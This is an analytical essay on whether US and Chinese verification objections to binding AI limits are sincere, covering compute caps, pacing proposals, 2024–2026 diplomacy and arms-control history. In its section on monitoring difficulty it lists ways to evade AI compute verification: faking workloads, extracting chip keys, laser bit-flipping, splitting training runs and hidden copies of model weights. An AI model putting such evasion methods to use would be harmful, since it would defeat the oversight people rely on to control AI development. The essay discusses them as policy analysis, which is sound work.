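# Are Verification Objections to AI Treaties Sincere or a Pretext for Racing?

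## The proposed limits and how Washington and Beijing have answered them

An international limit on artificial intelligence (AI) would be an agreement in which states cap or forbid some of the work that produces the most capable AI systems. No such agreement was in force in early December 2026. Most proposals centre on the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. A common reply is that neither country could verify the other's compliance. This verification objection holds that a state should refuse a limit because it could not detect violations reliably enough. Observers disagree about whether this doubt explains why the two governments have declined to limit AI, or whether each would decline anyway because it would rather try to win the AI race. Better monitoring could resolve a sincere doubt, but it would not change the position of a government that prefers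 to race.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a letter asking the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit" for AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also called for a coordinated slowdown, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, agreed with them, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Both governments rejected the idea on 14 September, ten days before President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping were due to meet in Washington. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, dismissed the American discussion as "fear-mongering".

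### What a binding limit would restrict

A binding limit is an obligation between states that caps or forbids some AI development. Statements of principle and agreements to hold talks do not count. Most proposals apply only to frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. That level rises as the technology improves, so a treaty that named particular models would soon be out of date. Its drafters need to restrict some quantity or activity instead.

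The limit usually proposed is on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Engineers can estimate how many arithmetic operations a training run takes, and a treaty could cap that number. Compute appeals to treaty designers because it depends on physical things: specialised chips, large buildings and a great deal of electricity. But it is only a proxy for the capabilities people fear. Researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed cap permits stronger models each year unless the parties keep lowering it.

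A limit could also apply directly to capabilities, for example by forbidding any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. This would target the danger more closely, but testing for compliance requires access to the model, and testers may not discover everything it can do. Amodei asked, as a bare minimum, that neither country use AI to develop biological weapons. That would ban a use rather than a capability, so a state could honour it while training models of any strength.

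Other proposals would restrict automated AI research, in which AI systems design and test their successors. Supporters of a restriction fear a feedback loop in which better systems speed up the research that produces still better ones, until humans can no longer follow what is happening. Such a restriction would be hard to police from outside, since a data centre running automated research looks much like one running ordinary programming jobs. Amodei's speed limit is a form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier capabilities without halting development. A pacing agreement could use any of these restrictions, though the parties would still have to agree on how to measure progress.

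### Verification, trust and enforcement

Verification is how one party checks whether another is keeping an agreement, and it depends as much on judgement as on equipment. A satellite photograph may show a large new data centre, but an official still has to decide whether the building violates the agreement. States collect some evidence through what arms controllers call national technical means, which are their own remote monitoring systems, such as satellites and seismometers, used without entering the other country. Other evidence requires on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a place on a party's territory. Remote monitoring is harder for AI because satellite images can reveal a big data centre by its size, cooling plant and power lines, but not which programs its chips are running.

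Trust means relying on the other side's word where evidence of compliance is missing. Monitoring reduces how much trust an agreement needs, but some is always necessary because no system catches every violation. Enforcement is what a state does after it finds a violation, such as imposing sanctions, withdrawing from the treaty or resuming the race. Even when the evidence of cheating is clear, a state may have no good response.

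These distinctions matter because officials who say the other side would cheat can mean different things. They may mean they couldn't detect the cheating, which is a verification objection in the strict sense. They may also mean they would detect it too late to catch up, which is partly a complaint about enforcement. Better monitoring would help with that only if it gave them enough time to respond.

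### The official record from 2024 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued separate accounts afterward, in which the Americans stressed Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese stressed American restrictions on Chinese technology. The talks created no obligations that either side would need to verify.

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) credits the Geneva dialogue with this understanding. Both governments published it in matching terms, so it is the least disputed item in the record. It is also the closest these early dealings came to a rule, because it names a decision that machines must not make. But it was a statement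 of principle that gave neither country a way to inspect the other's nuclear command system and placed no cap on AI development. The two governments held no formal discussions of AI risk for the next year and a half.

That gap ended with Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Guo announced on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The agreement included no limits or verification. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda, whereas US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors. On that description, the talks would deal with third parties such as terrorists and criminals and would not cover the two governments' own programmes. Xie Feng, China's ambassador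 in Washington, had spoken before the summit of a "race to the top" on safety, which suggests a wider range of subjects.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took longer. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) gave September as the new expected date and described the meeting as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. Chinese and American teams discussed AI alongside trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

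During the state visit of 23–25 September, the two governments established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Both items appear in the American account, which Stan (2026) quotes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and in the Chinese one, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The channel comes closer to a working mechanism than anything before it, but each government decides what to tell the other. The White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it equally unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. Neither government announced a cap on development or a right to inspect. Michael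 Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, added that dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

The September accounts differ on terminology. The Trump administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, and the White House said that both countries had agreed to use the term. Xinhua's list refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and mentions no agreement about terminology. The American usage can mislead because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability. In official American documents, SI means AI in general, so the SI Dialogue and the AI Dialogue are the same talks, and a promise about SI covers existing AI as well as future systems.

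Before the leaders met again, Bessent said the dialogue would let the two countries share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared test methods could one day support a limit on capabilities, since both sides would need to agree on what a model can do. But sharing methods falls far short of letting a rival run the tests.

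The American and Chinese accounts differ most on Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI remains under human control, a broader aim that does not mention armed forces. The fuller Chinese-language report by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, does not mention the agreement either. It uses the Chinese phrase for "super intelligence" only when paraphrasing Trump, and uses "artificial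 intelligence" in Xi's remarks.

Bessent's wording also varied within the interview. He described the rule at one point as covering "any military decisions" and at another as covering only major military actions. A single drone strike might fall under only the broader version. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. If it exists as Bessent described it, the understanding restricts how armed forces use AI. It rests on a spoken account from one side and has no announced means of verification. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

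### Sincere objection and pretext

Neither government has accepted a binding limit on AI development in these two and a half years. To learn why, we can ask whether each would accept the limit if it could be sure that the other side complied. A verification objection is sincere if the government would drop it once adequate monitoring with acceptable drawbacks became available. It is a pretext if the government gives it in public but would refuse the limit even if compliance were certain. A government that uses such a pretext prefers racing, meaning that it values continued competition above a limit that both sides keep. The question has to assume that the government being asked would also comply, because a government that hoped to cheat would accept a limit that bound only its rival.

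Some simple arithmetic makes the difference precise. Let *L* be the value that a government puts on a limit that both sides keep, *R* the value of an open race, and *C* the value of keeping the limit while the other side cheats, which it likes least. If it believes that the other side will comply with probability *p*, signing is worth *pL* + (1 − *p*)*C*. It gains by signing only if that exceeds *R*, which (as long as *L* is greater than *C*) means that

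*p* > (*R* − *C*) / (*L* − *C*).

If, for illustration, *L* is 10, *R* is 4 and *C* is −10, the threshold is 14/20, or 70 per cent. A government with these values is sincere in its objection, because it refuses when it thinks compliance is 50 per cent likely but signs once monitoring has raised its confidence above 70 per cent. If *L* is 3 and the other values stay the same, the threshold becomes 14/13, which is more than 100 per cent. This government prefers the race, and no monitoring system can give it enough confidence to sign.

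At even odds both governments refuse, and both can truthfully say that the other side might cheat. A pretext therefore need not involve a false statement about monitoring, because a government can have well-founded doubts that play no part in its decision. A public refusal cannot by itself show whether the objection is sincere, mainly because either set of values leads to the same refusal in the same words.

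The definition of a sincere objection mentions cost because inspection can hurt the inspected state, for example by exposing its secrets, weaknesses or targets. This harm is its transparency cost. If that cost were 7 in the first example, the government would get only 3 even if compliance were certain, less than the 4 it gets from racing. It would refuse the inspections on offer but might accept less intrusive ones.

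The refusals of September 2026 are even harder to interpret, because neither Trump nor Guo mentioned verification in the words Forlini quotes. This suggests that verification was not their stated reason for refusing. It doesn't show what either government would do if reliable monitoring were available, since leaders choose public reasons for many audiences and may refuse early in order to bargain later. Supportive statements are no better as evidence, because a government can call for human control of AI, as Xi did in Washington and Shenzhen, without having to decide whether to accept inspectors.

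No one had given either government a treaty text. Amodei's letter came from a company, and he combined the speed limit with his view that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China. Forlini found that people in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Beijing could have rejected that package because it thought the terms were unequal, regardless of what it believed about monitoring. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the advisory firm DGA, told Forlini that the two countries had not yet reached a baseline agreement on which models to test or how to test them.

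## The view that the doubts about verification are sincere

People who take the objection at face value start from the premise that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. The Harvard fellow Shlomit Wagman states this condition in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), and few supporters of limits dispute it. The sceptics argue that no monitoring now available could give either side that confidence about AI. If they are right, the probability of compliance in the earlier arithmetic would stay below the threshold even for a government that preferred a mutual limit to racing.

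Many people who want limits on AI also worry about verification, so opponents of limits did not invent the problem, even if some of them use it as a pretext. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt dangerous AI development, makes verification a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust each other. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). They would probably not have asked for new tools if they thought the existing ones were good enough.

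### Why AI is harder to monitor than missiles

Missiles in silos are well suited to monitoring. Drawing on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, Mark Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative* that a silo is large, stays in one place and looks like little else. Analysts can count silos in satellite photographs, and each extra missile adds a roughly known amount of military power, so a cap on missiles limits the military power people fear.

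AI is general-purpose software, and its uses leave few outward signs. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) give the example of one model being used for legal drafting, a phishing campaign and protein design on the same day while an inspector's inventory stays the same. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) judged a total ban on military AI infeasible because the technology is so widely available, but thought states might restrict particular uses.

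The chips are just as versatile. One data centre may run commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To learn whether a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips the site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are computing. Daley points out that the answers would also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites do national-security work. This is a severe case of the trade-off between transparency and security. *Arms control for artificial intelligence* (2023) cites Andrew Coe and Vaynman, who regard that trade-off as an important obstacle to arms control in general. A state can protect its secrets by narrowing the inspectors' access, but its rival then has more reason to suspect it.

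A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that can be copied and run by anyone with enough chips. Paul Scharre of CNAS told CyberScoop that one person leaking a model would be enough to end control over it. A government can cut up a missile in front of witnesses, but deleting a model in front of them proves little, because another copy may exist elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that models a developer never releases are also harder to monitor than public ones.

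A cheater could also evade a limit on compute by splitting a large training run among several companies or countries, so that no single site exceeded it. It could also improve a finished model without a new training run, since reasoning models become more capable when they use more computation on each answer. Sceptics also doubt the devices that would report on chips without exposing trade secrets. AI Frontiers lists attacks that sceptics expect from a determined government, including faking workloads, extracting secret keys from the hardware and using lasers to flip bits in a chip.

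All this would matter less if cheating paid off slowly. A few hidden missiles hardly change the balance between countries that own thousands. A hidden AI project might start the feedback loop that critics of automated research fear, and the cheater could then pull away before anyone reacted. Let *t* be the time from the start of a breach until its advantage becomes irreversible, *d* the time the other side takes to detect it, and *r* the time it takes to respond effectively. Monitoring is good enough if

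*d* + *r* < *t*.

Suppose a forbidden run gives a decisive advantage after four months, and the other country needs two months to restart its own programme. Inspectors must then detect the run within the first two months for that country to respond in time. Daley describes the worst case as discovering a run after the developer has trained and copied the model, which is too late to serve as a warning.

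### Maximum pressure before any agreement

The most experienced of the sceptics discussed here was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during Trump's first term and led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden. Writing before the Beijing summit of May 2026, Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, began with what China wants. He put it eight months behind the United States and thought its leaders believed they could close the gap. On his account they worry more about falling further behind than about terrorists misusing AI, and they treat safety talks as a route to American technology. (He cites the diplomats China sent to Geneva in 2024, though Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, list technology ministries in the delegation too.)

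He then noted that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China has also not been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which he credits with making American and Soviet leaders serious about limits. He concluded that China was extremely unlikely to accept a meaningful constraint, and that if it did, the agreement would be "impossible to verify" and China would be unlikely to keep it.

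Only the last part of this argument concerns verification, and McGuire gave no technical reason for it, though the difficulties with software, chips and copying could provide one. His evidence is about Chinese intentions, which matter for verification because a party with a strong motive to cheat needs closer monitoring. But China's reluctance to sign is a separate obstacle that better monitoring would not remove.

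He also qualified the word "impossible" when he proposed a remedy, since he thinks the United States could catch China cheating if its lead were large enough. He wants a "maximum pressure" campaign of tighter export controls, which he thinks could stretch the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He argued that a China that far behind would want even modest limits on American AI, and would be far more likely to comply because it would fear that superior American models would detect a violation and that the United States would retaliate.

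The inequality suggests an honest reason for linking verification to a lead. If China starts two years behind, a secret Chinese project needs longer to produce a decisive advantage, so *t* rises for the United States, which can then tolerate slower detection. But the same gap shortens *t* for China, which would have less time to answer an American breach and weaker tools for finding it. Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Beijing may therefore refuse a deal on the conditions that would reassure Washington.

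McGuire also values the American lead for its own sake, apart from any doubt about whether cheating can be detected. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he said the Biden administration had not tried to manage AI jointly with China because officials thought that far riskier than a significant American advantage, which they believed they could get. He added that the lasting aim of US policy should be to keep the largest possible lead, and that a bigger lead is always better than a smaller one.

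McGuire may be willing to accept a limit he could verify. When the host, Sebastian Mallaby, asked him about an alliance with China in place of chip controls, he answered in part that China would not have cooperated in good faith. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, read him as seeking eventual constraints on both countries, an aim they consider too ambitious for the present talks. An engineer with no stake in the contest could agree with his claim about detection, so that claim does not depend on his wish for a lead. His policy does depend on it, because someone who accepted every technical difficulty but did not care who was ahead might just as well recommend a joint programme to improve the monitoring.

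### Open exit and secret defection

A week before the same summit, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published *AI Dialogue with China*, which argues from history for talking to China but signing nothing. The paper distinguishes two ways a limit can hurt the party that honours it. In an open exit, another member leaves the treaty and builds what it likes while its former partners still have forces designed around the old limits. In a secret defection, another member stays in the treaty and cheats.

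The institute's example of open exit is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships. It appeared to work for about a decade, but Japan withdrew in 1934, after the other countries had spent years planning their navies around the treaty's limits. The institute's example of secret defection is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, while the countries that complied held theirs back.

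R Street Institute blames both failures on the difficulty of verification and how little a country loses by defecting. The naval case fits only part of that diagnosis. Japan announced that it was leaving, and the treaty's limits ran for two more years after its notice, so the other powers did not need inspectors to find out. But redesigning and building a fleet takes a long time, which means that *d* was close to zero and *r* was long. Better monitoring would not have helped the other powers, but a shorter response time would have. AI may allow a shorter response time, because a pacing agreement could leave a country's chips and research teams in place, ready to resume. The country that walked out would have the same advantage, and might have prepared in secret.

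The biological case is closer to AI. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, as Daley notes, just as one cluster of chips can run both permitted and forbidden work. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international verification system. Its history shows how badly a ban can fail when nobody monitors a dual-use technology, but not how well inspections would have worked. Daley attributes the lack of inspections partly to the physical difficulty of verification and partly to ordinary disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls.

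The institute argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because the number of parameters in a model (the values adjusted during training) is a poor guide to what it can do. That is a fair objection to counting parameters, but most proposals would instead cap compute, which is closer to tonnage, itself an imperfect guide to how well a ship would fight.

The R Street Institute also warns that if the United States limits its companies, other countries could catch up or overtake it. Verification could detect rivals that ignored the limit, but a fixed cap would erode a lead even if everyone obeyed it, because the countries behind could keep advancing until they reached the cap. The institute also wants the talks to avoid enforceable limits altogether, and better monitoring would make a limit more enforceable. At least part of its opposition would therefore remain if the monitoring problem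 were solved.

### Counting weapons and obeying the law

Michaela Dodge, a defence scholar, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies, object to the method of arms control itself. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank in Virginia, published their article on 13 July. Traditional treaties count and cap weapons, but Dodge and Hochberg argue that countries compete in AI through chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and that neither inspections nor caps can work on these. According to a footnote, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing this argument, based on a conversation with one of them, and both then edited it, so the argument should be judged more on its reasoning than on their expertise.

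That reasoning is strongest for weights and engineers. It is weaker for chips, which come from a small number of factories and which the article's own policy depends on controlling. The article calls for strict export controls on hardware and cloud access, including chips already in circulation, so the US government would have to know where a great many chips are. As evidence that compliance would be hard to enforce, it cites three men whom Singapore charged in February 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Such smuggling would weaken export controls as well as a treaty. The authors could reply that it would do more harm under a treaty, because the United States would slow down while China carried on, whereas imperfect export controls would still slow China.

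That difference is central to their other argument. They contend that American law generally backs treaties, so American companies would mostly comply, while the Communist Party would make sure the rules were not followed in China. Equal obligations would then, in practice, bind only the United States. If they are right about Chinese law, the United States needs to monitor China more intrusively than China needs to monitor the United States, and identical inspection rights would not give the two governments equal confidence.

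All three arguments here come from Americans, but Beijing could make a similar case about Washington on the same technical grounds. Governments that respect the law at home still run classified programmes. McGuire estimated that China would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, and a forbidden run would be easier to hide among the larger American stock of chips.

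Most of Dodge and Hochberg's history is not about detection. When Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars, the other parties knew but, as Dodge and Hochberg explain, lacked the political will to respond. Dodge and Hochberg also contradict McGuire on a factual question, whether China would sign an AI arms control treaty, though both sides expect it to cheat. They think China strongly prefers AI arms control because it intends to cheat and would gain from slowing the leader, whereas McGuire thinks China is deeply sceptical of arms control and unwilling to be bound.

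They would oppose a treaty even if the monitoring problem were solved, because they consider American and Chinese goals for the world order to be fundamentally at odds and conclude that "going as quickly as possible" is the only plausible way to stay ahead. Their technical points may still be correct.

### Detection in time

Fred Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of being caught deters a cheater only if the cheater also expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. Those consequences might include hostile world opinion, a political reaction from the injured country, or military steps to restore the position that country would have held without the agreement. A year later he put the problem as "after detection—what?", and Roberts (2001) returned to it in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*. Under an AI treaty, the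 injured country would have to resume its paused work and make up the lost months to restore its position, which may be impossible if the cheater's systems are already improving faster.

Arms control has never required certainty that nobody is cheating. According to the preface to Allan Krass's Cold War study of verification, total certainty is unobtainable, and the question is what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. American officials applied a similar test to the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the agency's deputy director said the United States wanted to be sure the Soviet Union had not exceeded the limits in any militarily significant way, and to detect such a violation in time to respond, which is the same requirement as *d* + *r* < *t*.

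By that standard, a treaty could miss many small experiments and still work if it caught the large projects early. Daley considers the training of a frontier model reasonably visible before the model is finished, because it takes so many chips and so much power and coordination. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) also finds plausible similarities between nuclear and AI verification, since nuclear inspectors have had to protect sensitive information and track dual-use items across a whole country. AI Frontiers goes further and contends that human inspectors inside the laboratories would be enough.

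The sceptics' best answer is that *t* may be very short for AI. Mallaby challenged this in his conversation with McGuire, arguing that even a self-improving system would need time to spread through companies and armed forces. McGuire agreed that the matter was more complicated than a sudden victory for whoever got there first. He said a follower could keep up through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a better one. That makes a brief lead less decisive when the leader sells access to its model, but it helps less against a cheater, who would keep the model hidden.

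How much monitoring is enough therefore depends on estimates that nobody has settled. Daley asks how large an undeclared run inspectors must be able to find, with what probability and how quickly. McGuire, R Street, and Dodge and Hochberg give no figures for these, so nobody can tell which monitoring system, if any, would satisfy them. Daley adds that if a large enough lead in AI proves lasting and decisive, the leading country has little reason to accept even excellent monitoring, because early warning helps its rival.

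## The view that verification is a cover for wanting to win

Critics of arms policy have long suspected that governments complain about verification when they do not want an agreement at all. Allan Krass described this suspicion in *The politics of verification*, a chapter of his 1985 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. His example was a proposed ban on anti-satellite weapons, which the Reagan administration maintained nobody could verify. One analysis concluded that many of the administration's officials opposed any such ban, and other analysts made a strong case that monitoring would work. Krass thought such cases strengthened the suspicion, but he also found genuine concerns about most arms control proposals and thought nobody had ever been able to tell how much of the worry was real.

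Few writers make this charge about AI. Daley comes closest. He expects some objections to a compute limit to expose real defects and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements", conditions that opponents add to make an agreement fail. He is predicting what would happen with a treaty that nobody has negotiated, and he doesn't accuse either government of using this tactic now.

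The blogger Scott Alexander's satire *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026) makes a similar point. A supporter of a mutual pause offers to let each country monitor the other's data centres, then asks whether the opponent is worried about cheating, a Chinese refusal or lost economic benefits. The opponent keeps answering that a one-sided pause would let China win. Alexander's explicit complaint is that such people attack a one-sided pause when almost nobody has proposed one, though a reader could infer that no monitoring would satisfy this opponent.

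More has been published on the AI race as an excuse for avoiding regulation at home. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the belief that dropping safety rules will win the race persists because it "serves powerful interests". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies used the fear of China to seek military contracts and looser rules. Washington can regulate American companies without inspecting anything in China, so this evidence is about the wish to race and does not show whether doubts about verification are sincere.

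Specialists in verification usually assume the opposite. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, argues that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can check compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes global political will like America's after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then examines how to detect cheating. That assumption is reasonable for designing a monitoring system, but it presupposes an answer to the question in dispute. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that monitoring can help reveal a breach but cannot give either state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology and relative power change.

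Proponents of the pretext view also have to explain why the two governments have so often objected on grounds other than verification. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that in September 2026 Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy. Stanciuc reported that Trump also told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. Because Trump says this openly, he has little need of a pretext, so the charge better fits the officials, legislators and analysts who do cite verification. The case for the charge rests on four indirect arguments.

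### Silence about acceptable monitoring

A government that wanted a limit and doubted only the other side's compliance would have good reason to say what monitoring would satisfy it. It could specify how many inspectors it wanted, which sites they would visit and which chip records they would see. Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have published such terms.

Chinese state television published a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the September talks. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) gives two conditions from the post. Washington should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and it should first prove that any rules bind its own companies, including by subjecting them to third-party audits. The think tank thought American state laws and investigations already came close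 to meeting the second condition. Neither condition describes what inspectors could do in China.

The Center for American Progress cites a Reuters report that the US government had floated asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. Self-policing is an odd thing to request if the government's main worry is Chinese cheating. But the proposal concerned cyberattacks, and a government might accept self-policing there while demanding much more before it capped its own AI development.

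The silence may be an innocent bargaining tactic. If Washington announced that it would accept ten inspections a year, Beijing could treat ten as an opening bid and push for fewer. Detailed terms would also hint at which violations American intelligence could not detect on its own. Officials may not even know what to ask for, a point Scott Singer makes in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). He calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

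A government may also think it pointless to discuss monitoring before the parties have agreed on what to limit. Soviet negotiators held this view for decades. SIPRI quotes Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet ambassador at the nuclear test ban talks, who compared the American approach to arguing over how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. The Americans could reply that shooting the bear made no sense if nobody knew how to preserve the skin. Krass thought both sides were sincere.

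A government may avoid saying publicly which verification terms it would accept in order to protect its bargaining position. This explains private silence less well, because governments can exchange terms confidentially. But publishing terms would not prove sincerity either. Cold War governments sometimes made proposals they knew the other side would reject so that it would be blamed for the failure, which one historian called "onus-shifting". Silence is therefore weak evidence of a pretext, and offering terms is good evidence of sincerity only if the other side could plausibly accept them.

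### Promises that nobody can check

In 2024 both governments jointly endorsed human control of AI for nuclear weapons, and in 2026 they endorsed human control of AI in separate accounts that differed. Neither endorsement came with any means of verification. If a lack of verification were what stopped them from making agreements, they should have refused to make these statements too.

The usual reply is that governments give up little by keeping such statements. By the earlier arithmetic, a government that loses little when the other side cheats can sign with little confidence that the other side will comply. Each government presumably wants to control its own nuclear weapons whatever its rival does, so it would lose almost nothing by keeping the promise alone. Suppose a government values the outcome at 5 if both sides keep the statement, 4 if there is no statement, and 3.9 if it keeps the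 statement while the other side cheats. It would then sign if it put the chance of the other side complying above 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent, so even a very suspicious government would sign.

A cap on frontier AI is different because the party that obeys it could fall behind. With the values used earlier for a sincere government, the threshold was 70 per cent. The same government could therefore sign an unverified statement and refuse an unverified cap without inconsistency. The statements show only that neither Washington nor Beijing demands verification of everything on principle, and hardly anyone claims that they do.

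### A standard of proof that keeps rising

No monitoring system can show that a country has hidden nothing, so an opponent can always describe one more way to cheat. If inspectors could find 90 per cent of forbidden training runs, the opponent could ask for 95 and then 99. Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, writes that opponents of arms control have used "unfalsifiable technical claims" to justify opposition whose real motives were political or parochial. Defenders of the pretext view can point to the nuclear test ban talks, where the two sides argued for years over how much inspection was enough.

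People can also have honest reasons to demand stricter verification over time, because more efficient training makes smaller hidden runs dangerous. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations, and each year researchers need only a third as many operations to reach the same capability. After two years, a cheater could build the model that the cap was meant to prevent with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors could safely miss a hidden run of that size when the treaty began, but now they would have to find it. Monitoring would have to become nine times as sensitive just to keep the original level of protection.

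Daley describes another way the standard can rise, even if the governments themselves act in good faith. When a country limits inspectors' access to protect its secrets, security agencies and politicians whose consent the treaty needs can cite the remaining doubt to demand more proof. Meeting that demand requires more intrusive inspection, which increases the fear of espionage.

He suggests that experts test claims about evasion against threats the parties agreed on in advance, with independent replication and disclosed funding. This would make it harder to invent a new technical problem whenever an agreement came close. For now, the argument from rising standards is a prediction about AI based on nuclear history, because Washington and Beijing have not agreed on any standard for AI monitoring that either could raise.

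### Public money for detection

If cheating were the only obstacle to a valuable agreement, governments would have a strong incentive to pay for better ways to detect cheating. Low spending on verification research would then suggest that they did not much want the agreement. Supporting this argument requires knowing how much the United States and China spend on such research, but the best-known public budgets for AI oversight measure other spending.

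Chatham House, a think tank in London, gives two of those budgets. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it announced its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2023. Chatham House estimates that the major private laboratories spend more than that in a week. The European Union allocated €1 billion to implementing and enforcing its AI Act. The British money was for a whole institute and the European money is for domestic law, so neither sum is a budget for research on verifying treaties, and neither comes from the American or Chinese government.

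The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. These requests show that Washington was willing to spend heavily on AI it considered important to security, but they don't show how much it spent on ways to detect violations of a future agreement. Until someone can compare them with verification budgets, the inference that low spending on verification means the objections are insincere remains a suspicion.

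Even a reliable spending figure would be hard to interpret. Intelligence agencies that watch foreign data centres are developing national technical means, whether or not their budgets mention a treaty. Officials who track smuggled chips also learn things that inspectors would need to know. A young field may have few projects ready to absorb a large grant, though this is a poor excuse for a government that never funds the early work.

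A government might also spend little because it does not believe the danger is serious. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) attributes states' acceptance of international nuclear inspections to a strong belief that nuclear war posed an unacceptable risk. Without that belief, they might have considered the inspections too expensive or an affront to their sovereignty. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly argues that world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive AI verification today, but may become more willing if they think it is necessary to avoid a race to catastrophe.

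A government that thinks the danger is remote may see little value in a limit, even one that everyone obeys. It prefers racing in the sense used here, and if it cites verification, that is a pretext, but it may not be seeking domination. A frightening accident might change its mind, but better monitoring would not. Singer thinks Beijing's rejection of a slowdown is probably not permanent, and that its position may well change if Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

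### Lies, motivated beliefs and coalitions

The word "cover" suggests deliberate deception, as when an official privately thinks inspectors could catch any important violation but tells the public they could not. Proof would probably have to come from private records or testimony, and none of the writers discussed here offers such evidence about AI.

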